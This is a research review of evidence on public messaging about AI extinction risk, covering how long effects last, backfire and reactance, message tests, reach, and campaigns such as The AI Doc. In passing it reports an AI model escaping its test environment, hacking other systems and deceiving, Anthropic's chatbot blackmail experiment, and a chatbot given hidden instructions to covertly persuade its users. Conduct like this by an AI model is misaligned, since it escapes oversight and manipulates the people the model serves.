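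In more recent experiments, described in PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, sensational wording at first made people believe a headline less, but that doubt had gone two weeks later. The same happened when participants read a full article with the headline. A sensational warning about AI might therefore persuade more people in the long run than it does at first. But a campaign that relies on people forgetting why they doubted a claim is hard to defend, and a game's effect can't be counted on to grow by itself.

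### The claim that half persists

AI-risk campaigners sometimes assume that about half of an effect lasts. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, a post about the Existential Risk Observatory's first study of articles and videos, writes that the study did not investigate how long effects last, but that "about half of the measured effects tend to persist over time". The post attributes this to unnamed "previous research" and gives no length of time, so the figure could refer to effects after a week or after a year.

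Half is a plausible rough estimate of how much of an effect remains after the first few weeks. The climate text kept 52% of its effect after eight days and 38% after 29. The video kept 78% after 29 days in the most favourable experiment. The point estimate for *Bad News* had fallen to 31% of its original size after nine days. In the experiment on election rumours, about three-fifths of the effect on the rumour that voters had discussed remained after the vote. These results vary too much to support a general rule, and none of them shows that fading stops at half.

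If the claim holds for the Observatory's own result, the rise of 6.8 percentage points in the estimated risk of extinction would shrink to a lasting rise of 3.4 points. That calculation assumes the whole immediate rise was a real change of mind, which a study without a control group cannot establish.

### What delayed evidence exists on AI

Hardly any study of AI-risk messages has measured how long the effects last. Wilson, AI Impacts, Hoes and Gilardi, Ward and Noetel, Hou and colleagues, and Field all asked their final questions in the same session as the reading. So did the Observatory, both in its first study and in *AI X-risk in the News*. Kestin and Soares did not report a later survey of their Harvard audience. The small studies of games about biased or unreliable AI did not survey players weeks later either.

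*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) claims that campaigns centred on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". Its message test, with 1,063 respondents, found that existential risk was the weakest theme and that jobs and children were the strongest. Such a test measures people's immediate reactions to a message, and the effects of the strongest themes could still fade faster than those of the others.

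The clearest exception is Margalit and Raviv's experiment with American workers, which was about the use of AI in government, not extinction. Expert comments about AI still affected workers' opinions four to seven days after they read them. The experiment did not measure opinions right after the reading, so it is unknown how much of the change had faded by the later measurement.

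## When a message backfires or meets an opposing one

A message can leave a campaign worse off than saying nothing would have. Campaigners tend to call any disappointing result a backfire, so the word covers several different failures, and researchers have to ask different questions to detect each one.

Suppose a game warns players that AI could cause human extinction. The table shows how it might fail.

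| Outcome | What happens to the players | What a study would find |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | They think what they thought before | Players answer like the control group, in a study large enough to notice a difference |
| Backfire on the belief | They come to think extinction is less likely | Players' estimates fall below the control group's |
| Reactance against the messenger | They resent being pushed | Trust in the game's makers falls, whatever happens to the estimates |
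| Harm to another concern | They care less about, say, biased decisions | Ratings of other harms fall |
| Resignation | They worry more but conclude that nothing can be done | Worry rises while willingness to act falls |

If a survey measures only how worried players are, researchers could count a game as a success even when it leaves players resentful, distracted or resigned. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, but most evidence on resentment and resignation comes from research on topics other than AI.

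### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that evidence can strengthen the belief it contradicts. In their study, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the United States had found such weapons. This may happen because people who feel attacked think up replies, which give them more reasons for their belief.

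Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on other subjects. According to Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording of it did not. They eventually tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably backfired.

Other researchers have also struggled to reproduce the backfire effect. It has appeared only in subgroups, such as strong partisans, and the subgroups have differed from study to study. That pattern could be due to chance, because a researcher who checks enough subgroups will probably find a statistically significant change in the wrong direction in at least one.

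Most researchers now think that messages rarely strengthen the beliefs they dispute, and that people usually move at least slightly towards accurate information, even when it reflects badly on their side. But the experiments behind this view tested corrections of checkable facts, and a warning about extinction is a forecast, which can't be checked yet.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most read one optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, and the rest read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic statement lowered it only among people who had been pessimistic.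 This pattern is the opposite of a backfire, which would have strengthened each group's original view.

A message should be most likely to backfire when it attacks part of someone's political identity, and in the United States AI is only partly tied to political identity. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center calls the relative lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in three states. They found broad early support for AI policy in both parties, partly because party leaders had not yet signalled what their members should think.

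Those signals are now appearing. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found clear differences by party, though none of the Republicans interviewed opposed all regulation. Liberals have also become much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Party loyalties on AI risk are still mostly unsettled, but a campaign could help to settle them by making its warning sound like one party's cause, and people might then reject the warning because of who believes it.

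### Resentment of the messenger

Reactance is a milder and better-documented problem than backfire. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that language threatening people's freedom to choose increased reactance, with a correlation of 0.20, or about 0.4 SD. It also increased anger (r = 0.21), and angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23). If anger were the only route by which forceful wording did harm, the total harm would be roughly

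0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05,

which is about 0.1 SD. That would halve the effect of a message that otherwise persuaded people by 0.2 SD, but it would not reverse it. The true cost through anger may be smaller, because people who already disagree with a message are probably more likely to get angry at it.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions from 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Petrova's article about this work, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (2026), gives the typical triggers as words like "must", exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. Milder messages used words like "could" and "consider". A larger number of forceful features did not predict a stronger reaction, so a writer cannot judge how much a text will annoy people by counting its commands.

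The resentment can also damage trust in whoever sent the message. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* describes a study in which appeals to individuals about climate change lowered people's ratings of scientists' and activists' expertise, integrity and benevolence. A campaign on AI could similarly persuade people on one point but make them trust the campaign less the next time.

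Games may provoke less resistance because players choose what to do. But a game that punishes every choice except the one its designer prefers could still feel like a lecture. In the game about wealth inequality, players' general tendency to resist being told what to think did not significantly affect the result.

### Fear without action

Frightening messages about health usually change attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. They tend to work better when they recommend a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated. AI risk is a harder case because people can't protect themselves from extinction with a single action. If a game ends in disaster whatever players do, they might conclude that action is pointless.

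To measure concern and willingness to act, Battiston and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
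|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement did not produce resignation, but it did not mobilise people either. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but in their results only the optimistic and balanced statements, which offered some reassurance, had that effect. The statements were about jobs, which governments know how to protect to some extent. Statements about extinction might make people feel more helpless.

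Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read, so the figures in the table show what people said they intended to do.

### Why the weakest message is not a backfire

The most cited argument against talking about extinction comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two staff members of the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, wrote it with colleagues from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

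The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. The participant picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and rarely as the worst. Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with ratings, where people call everything important.

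Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

The Seismic test ranked messages without a control group, so it cannot show whether a low-ranked message helps a little, does nothing or does harm. If six messages raised willingness to sign a petition by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 percentage points, the one that added a single point would rank last even though it worked. The test also relied on people's judgement of what would move them, and Graham and Coppock showed that such judgements can be unreliable.

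Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, scored so low that without it the theme's average would have been about zero, the middle of the scale. Wording may also have lowered the existential-risk messages' scores, but those scores were consistently low across groups, so wording is less likely to be the whole explanation.

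In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A theme like job loss can therefore outperform competing messages without leading to much political action.

### From present harms to future ones

A campaign can address both jobs and extinction by starting with one and moving to the other. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that tried this with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and mid-August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

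The script that worked began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. After that, it covered future dangers, including people using AI to gain control over others and AI threatening humanity by itself. It ended with specific policies, such as government testing, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch".

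The first version supported its claims about future dangers with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, instead of an incident. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face story, which most participants had not heard, the claims about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general.

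These are useful clues about how to write a script, but weak evidence of how large its effect would be. Engagious does not name a sponsor or give the size of the groups, and it reports no scores or control group. The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the incident. Engagious also did not report testing the same material in another order, so a script that began with the incident might have done just as well.

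Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, a campaign for those policies may not need to persuade people that AI poses an extinction risk.

### Do people avoid the subject of extinction?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages but acknowledges that no direct experimental evidence supports them in the case of AI.

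One reason a message might backfire is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever disturbed it. But explicit warnings have raised concern in several studies. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised it slightly, and Hou and colleagues' packet of warnings raised it more clearly. At Harvard, the share of Kestin and Soares' audience who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85% after an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title.

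This evidence counts against the idea that people reject such a message once they have heard it. It is weaker evidence about people who would never listen, because the Harvard audience chose to come and participants in the other studies were paid to read. Someone who avoids thoughts of death might not open the game. Yet in Seismic's own search data, searches for "AI suicide" rose far above searches for "AI extinction" when the news covered teenagers' deaths, which suggests that reminders of death can also attract attention.

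Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If a system's abilities double every year, they will be 32 times as great after five years. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will predict that they will be only six times as great, and may think there is plenty of time.

Some public comments fit the idea that people misjudge growth. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people in 2023 why they rejected the statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, about 22% said that AI was not yet a threat. But people can hold that view without misjudging growth, for instance if they expect progress to stall. The most common objection, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and many people disliked the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war. Misjudging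 growth also doesn't easily explain why most voters who already think extinction is likely leave AI out of their top two issues.

The lack of personal reference is the most plausible of the three explanations. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and few can relate an AI takeover to themselves. This would explain why messages about jobs and children did well. But personal relevance is not essential. Battiston and colleagues' statements changed views on policy without changing how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, which suggests people were thinking about society. The As-If Machine experiments showed that making a subject feel closer does not always change attitudes by much.

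The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments mostly measured concern, while the Seismic test was about what would make people act. A warning can make people more concerned about extinction but do little to get them to sign a petition.

### What happens when the other side replies

Nearly all tests of AI messages give people one side of the argument and question them before they hear a reply. Outside the laboratory, companies and politicians do reply. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, negative accounts of AI's environmental impact raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Positive accounts lowered it by 4.2 points, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. No participant read both kinds, but if the effects added up, reading both would raise support by only about 1 point.

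Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement is a more direct test, since it combined the hopes and fears of the other two. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Added together, these effects would be a rise of 4.1 points, close to the 4.0 that the balanced statement produced. For mentions of job losses, the separate effects would add up to a rise of 9.2 points, but the balanced statement produced a rise of 5.5. On both measures, including the optimistic side removed a large part of the pessimistic statement's effect without reversing it. The balanced politician also promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, so the statements differed in more than their arguments.

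Message testers can also use claims that opponents could discredit. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that Blue Rose's test of a political advertisement included the claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says the figure has no credible basis. An advertisement like that might be much less effective once an opponent challenged the figure.

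A campaigner can raise the objections first. Such a two-sided message costs something, because it takes up space and tells some people about objections they had not considered. In return, it should inoculate people against those objections if it answers them well. The choice depends on how likely a reply is:

effect after a possible reply = effect alone − (chance of a reply × loss if there is one).

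Suppose a one-sided message has an effect of 0.20 SD, which falls to 0.04 SD if people hear a reply, while a two-sided message has an effect of 0.15 SD, which falls to 0.09 SD after a reply.

| Chance of hearing a reply | One-sided message | Two-sided message |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 50% | 0.12 SD | 0.12 SD |
| 100% | 0.04 SD | 0.09 SD |

With these invented figures, the one-sided message would do better in an ordinary experiment, but the other would do better in a campaign on a subject as widely debated as AI.

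Whether an objection is answered probably matters as much as whether it is raised. In the AI Impacts poll, estimates of the risk tended to fall when participants read a list of objections with no reply. At Harvard, Kestin put objections to Soares, who could respond, and estimates rose. After hearing both sides, the audience was also more confident in its estimates, with average confidence rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The poll and the Harvard event differed in many other ways, including who took part, and neither compared answered objections with unanswered ones.

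*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even when the question mentioned that the United States might lose its lead. However, a well-funded campaign would repeat that argument for months, which could reduce support more than one clause in a survey question does.

Engagious also tested an opposing script, but participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. This may only show that the script was weak. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans about unattributed quotations from public figures. About as many agreed (32%) as disagreed (31%) with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. More agreed (38%) than disagreed (18%) with Sam Altman's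 more modest claim that AI will speed up scientific progress, so his claim would be the better one to test a warning about AI against.

### Who delivers the message

Removing the speakers' names helped Toscano and Stone compare arguments, but in politics people usually know who is talking. The messenger made almost no difference in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, where the information came from either a scientist or a journalist. However, neither is an obvious political opponent, and the conservatives in the Engagious groups were unmoved by warnings from technology executives.

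Party seems to matter more. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. Telling participants beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, but didn't make the message backfire.

Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would hold AI companies liable for harm to children. Participants said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate, so this study also relied on unreliable self-reports of change. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions more trustworthy than the size of any reported shift. The survey's publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, had campaigned against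 blocking states from regulating AI, one of the policies the survey covered.

Neither experiment attributed a warning about extinction to rival politicians. A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, focused on the audience rather than the speaker. It asked people to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then to divide $100 among four organisations dealing with different effects of AI. It had no published results by early December.

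## From experiments to public opinion and action

Experiment participants are paid to read a message, but most of the public scrolls past it. The effect on the public is therefore smaller than the effect an experiment measures.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, an idea they take from the political scientist John Zaller. People must first receive a message, and only then can they accept or reject it. Roughly,

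average effect on the public = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it.

To measure acceptance, they recruited 5,198 people from Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

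Getting people to talk to the chatbot was much harder. The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with it. Of the 8,253 users who saw an advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of the adults who saw it.

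Even people who can't avoid a message may ignore it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

The researchers used the lowest guess, 1%, to estimate that such advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for a chatbot. But they assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the survey. With the median guess, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, so the chatbot's apparent advantage depends on using the lowest guess. Like the chatbot, a game has the disadvantage that people have to choose to open it.

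### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on what happens when people use a persuasive chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September.

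In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. Attitudes toward a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation.

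Many people never received the covert message. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of the group never encountered basic income.

This explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found. The covert arguments were evidently weak even when people heard them. They were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

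Timing and demand effects may also have widened the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Participants could easily tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

Velez and colleagues had reasons to think survey experiments might overstate persuasion, since they guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place, or understate it, since participants talk only once to an unfamiliar chatbot. A chatbot in everyday use can earn a user's trust and repeat its arguments for weeks. In this experiment, repetition did not seem to help. The effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings for arguments heard over twice as many but were no more persuaded.

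The field experiment was not entirely realistic either. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, both of which probably made persuasion easier. But they also kept the chatbot's instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, and a determined company might push harder. Even so, users of the covert version were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

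A game about AI risk is open about its subject, so finishing one is more like having the open conversation. The 0.36 SD figure is therefore more relevant for players, though it comes from a different medium and a less familiar issue. The effect on the public as a whole depends mostly on how many people play.

### From attitudes to petitions and donations

Campaigns usually want people to act as well as agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with British adults from Prolific. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, while a control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions covered issues such as nuclear war, child poverty and facial recognition, but not AI catastrophe. A signature counted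 only if the participant went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the conversations raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the petition's sponsor an average of £0.08 more from a bonus of between £0.50 and £4. In the second experiment, with 9,950 people in March 2026, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 points and the share who directed a 25-pence donation to the sponsor by 6.1 points.

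Changes in attitude did not predict changes in behaviour. The researchers tested whether the versions of the conversation that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, these estimates are very imprecise, and the experiments could have missed even a fairly strong link. The correlations also compare versions rather than individuals, so they do not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

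Two other findings support the distinction. First, conversations full of facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes, but in the second experiment they produced the smallest rise in signatures (16.2 points), while a version that could combine all the tactics produced the largest (23.7 points). Second, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose mostly among people who did.

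Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as the difference between persuading people and mobilising them. Many Americans are already worried about AI, so a campaign might get more signatures by asking them to act than by trying to worry everyone else. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs did not make people more willing to sign a petition, but it did not urge them to sign one either. A game meant to produce signatures should probably ask for them directly.

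But signing a petition during a paid survey takes little effort. The experiments did not test whether a conversation could get someone to attend a meeting, call a legislator or change their vote.

### How a million views can become 300 changed minds

The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a million people see a link to a game about AI risk, 3% start it and 40% of those finish. If 5% of finishers change their view and half of those keep the change, then

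1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 300 people.

Doubling any of these numbers would double the result, so the most important factor is the one with the most room to grow. The last column of the table shows, for each step, how much the result would grow if that step worked perfectly and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Assumed share | People left | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
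| See the link | – | 1,000,000 | Limited only by the size of the audience |
| Start the game | 3% | 30,000 | 33 times |
| Finish it | 40% | 12,000 | 2.5 times |
| Change their view | 5% | 600 | 20 times |
| Keep the change | 50% | 300 | 2 times |

The number of players whose views stay changed depends most on how many people see the link and what share of them start the game. Persuading more players could in theory multiply that number by 20, but no known message persuades everyone. If every player who changed their view kept the change, the number would still be only 600.

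Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes the same argument about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A designer with a decent game may therefore gain more from finding a large audience than from spending another year on the story.

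The assumed figures may even be too high. The example assumes that 1.2% of people who see the link finish the game. In the Meta test, only 0.9% of people who saw the advertisement wrote two messages to the chatbot, though they were offered a dollar to talk to it.

The steps also affect each other. A link on a forum about AI safety might lead 30% of visitors to start the game, but most of them would already agree with its message. A misleading headline could attract more players who then quit after a minute. The calculation also leaves out people who never play but hear about the game from a friend.

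### Paid creators and television advertisements

Several campaigns in 2026 tried to reach more people through existing audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced online creators. Fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also funded 30 digital media projects about AI safety.

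The British non-profit ControlAI has drawn far more views by sponsoring creators with existing audiences than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode of the science channel *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Sponsored creators do not necessarily share the campaign's fears. Hank Green, the host of *SciShow*, told a newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

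Presentation can also change a video's reach. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail. It flopped at first, but after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, it reached 10 million views. The change made more people click, but nobody measured what they believed afterwards, and a view count does not show how much of the video they watched.

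FLI also bought conventional advertising. Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026) announced on 9 February that the Protect What's Human campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026), $1.2 million of that was for television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina.

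### *The AI Doc* and the charge of false balance

The most prominent attempt to reach the public was the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. In the film, Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and the heads of leading AI companies what kind of world his child will inherit.

The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It took $1,271,825 in the US over two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, which would be roughly 106,000 tickets at an assumed $12 each. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Many more people may therefore have seen the trailer than saw the film in a cinema.

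The film reached Netflix and other major streaming services by 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology told supporters in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That is how many people have access, and no published figure shows how many watched. The organisation, whose co-founders appear in the film, hoped to create "massive public pressure". Its web page for the film offers a discussion guide and invites viewers to act by joining a campaign called the Human Movement.

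Critics accuse the film of false balance, or presenting claims as equally credible when the evidence favours one side. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that the film puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts human extinction. Weiss-Blatt argues that it lends authority to baseless fears and omits its interviewees' more extreme proposals, such as a 20-year pause in AI development.

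Emily Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, has a different complaint. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, write that the film promotes the exaggerations of both "doomers" and "boosters" without checking their facts. A panel of Dartmouth professors made a similar criticism after a campus screening in May. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* reports that they welcomed the range of voices but thought the film amplified hype and anxiety and gave too little attention to AI's present harms.

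Whether the balance is false depends on how strong the case for existential risk is, which experts dispute. Specific errors are easier to judge. An interviewee says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail "on its own", but Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers had revised the scenario through hundreds of prompts to produce that result. She objects less convincingly to the claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She lists consumer, employment and civil rights laws that apply to AI, but these mostly govern how companies use it rather than how they develop it.

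None of these critics measured the film's effect on viewers. A viewer could come away understanding the range of expert opinion better and the blackmail experiment worse, and a survey that measured only worry would detect neither change.

### Why nobody can take credit for rising concern

Americans became more worried about AI between 2025 and 2026, and both campaigners and their critics have reasons to attribute the rise to the campaigns. Campaigners can use it to show donors that their work is effective. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed negative feelings about AI on what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex", which implies that the public would be calmer without it.

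The timing does not support giving the film much credit. Most of the rise in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good had already appeared in a Quinnipiac poll released three days after the film opened, and Quinnipiac's September figure was slightly lower. Politico's September poll ended on the day the Center for Humane Technology announced the Netflix release.

Too much else happened in the same months to separate the causes. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) notes that AI-driven hacks and other incidents caused alarm after the film came out. In September, the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown. But Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, usually without disclosing it. Against such publicity, a campaign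 could have kept concern from falling and still appear to have had no effect.

The causation may also be reversed, since a film about AI is easier to sell to a worried public. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not solve this problem, because viewers choose to watch, just as Kestin and Soares' audience chose to attend.

FLI's advertisements offered a better opportunity because they started in only five states. Researchers could have compared the change in concern there with the change elsewhere, which would largely cancel out the effect of national news. But the announcement does not describe the five states as randomly chosen, and a campaign may well choose states where AI is already a political issue. Randomly choosing among many television markets would avoid this bias. The comparison would also include any effect on people who hear about the advertisements from others.

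Such a study is difficult because it needs so many people. Because many people ignore advertisements, the average effect could easily be as small as 0.02 SD. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group, and more if people in the same market tend to have similar opinions.

A cheaper way to test a film or game is to randomly invite some members of a survey panel to watch or play it, then question everyone weeks later in a survey that does not mention it. Suppose 40% of those invited watch the film, compared with 5% of the others, and concern is 0.07 SD higher in the invited group. The invitation led an extra 35% of the group to watch, so the film's effect on those people is 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 0.20 SD, provided the invitation itself did not change anyone's opinion. Researchers must survey everyone they invited, which the Instagram study of prebunking did not do.
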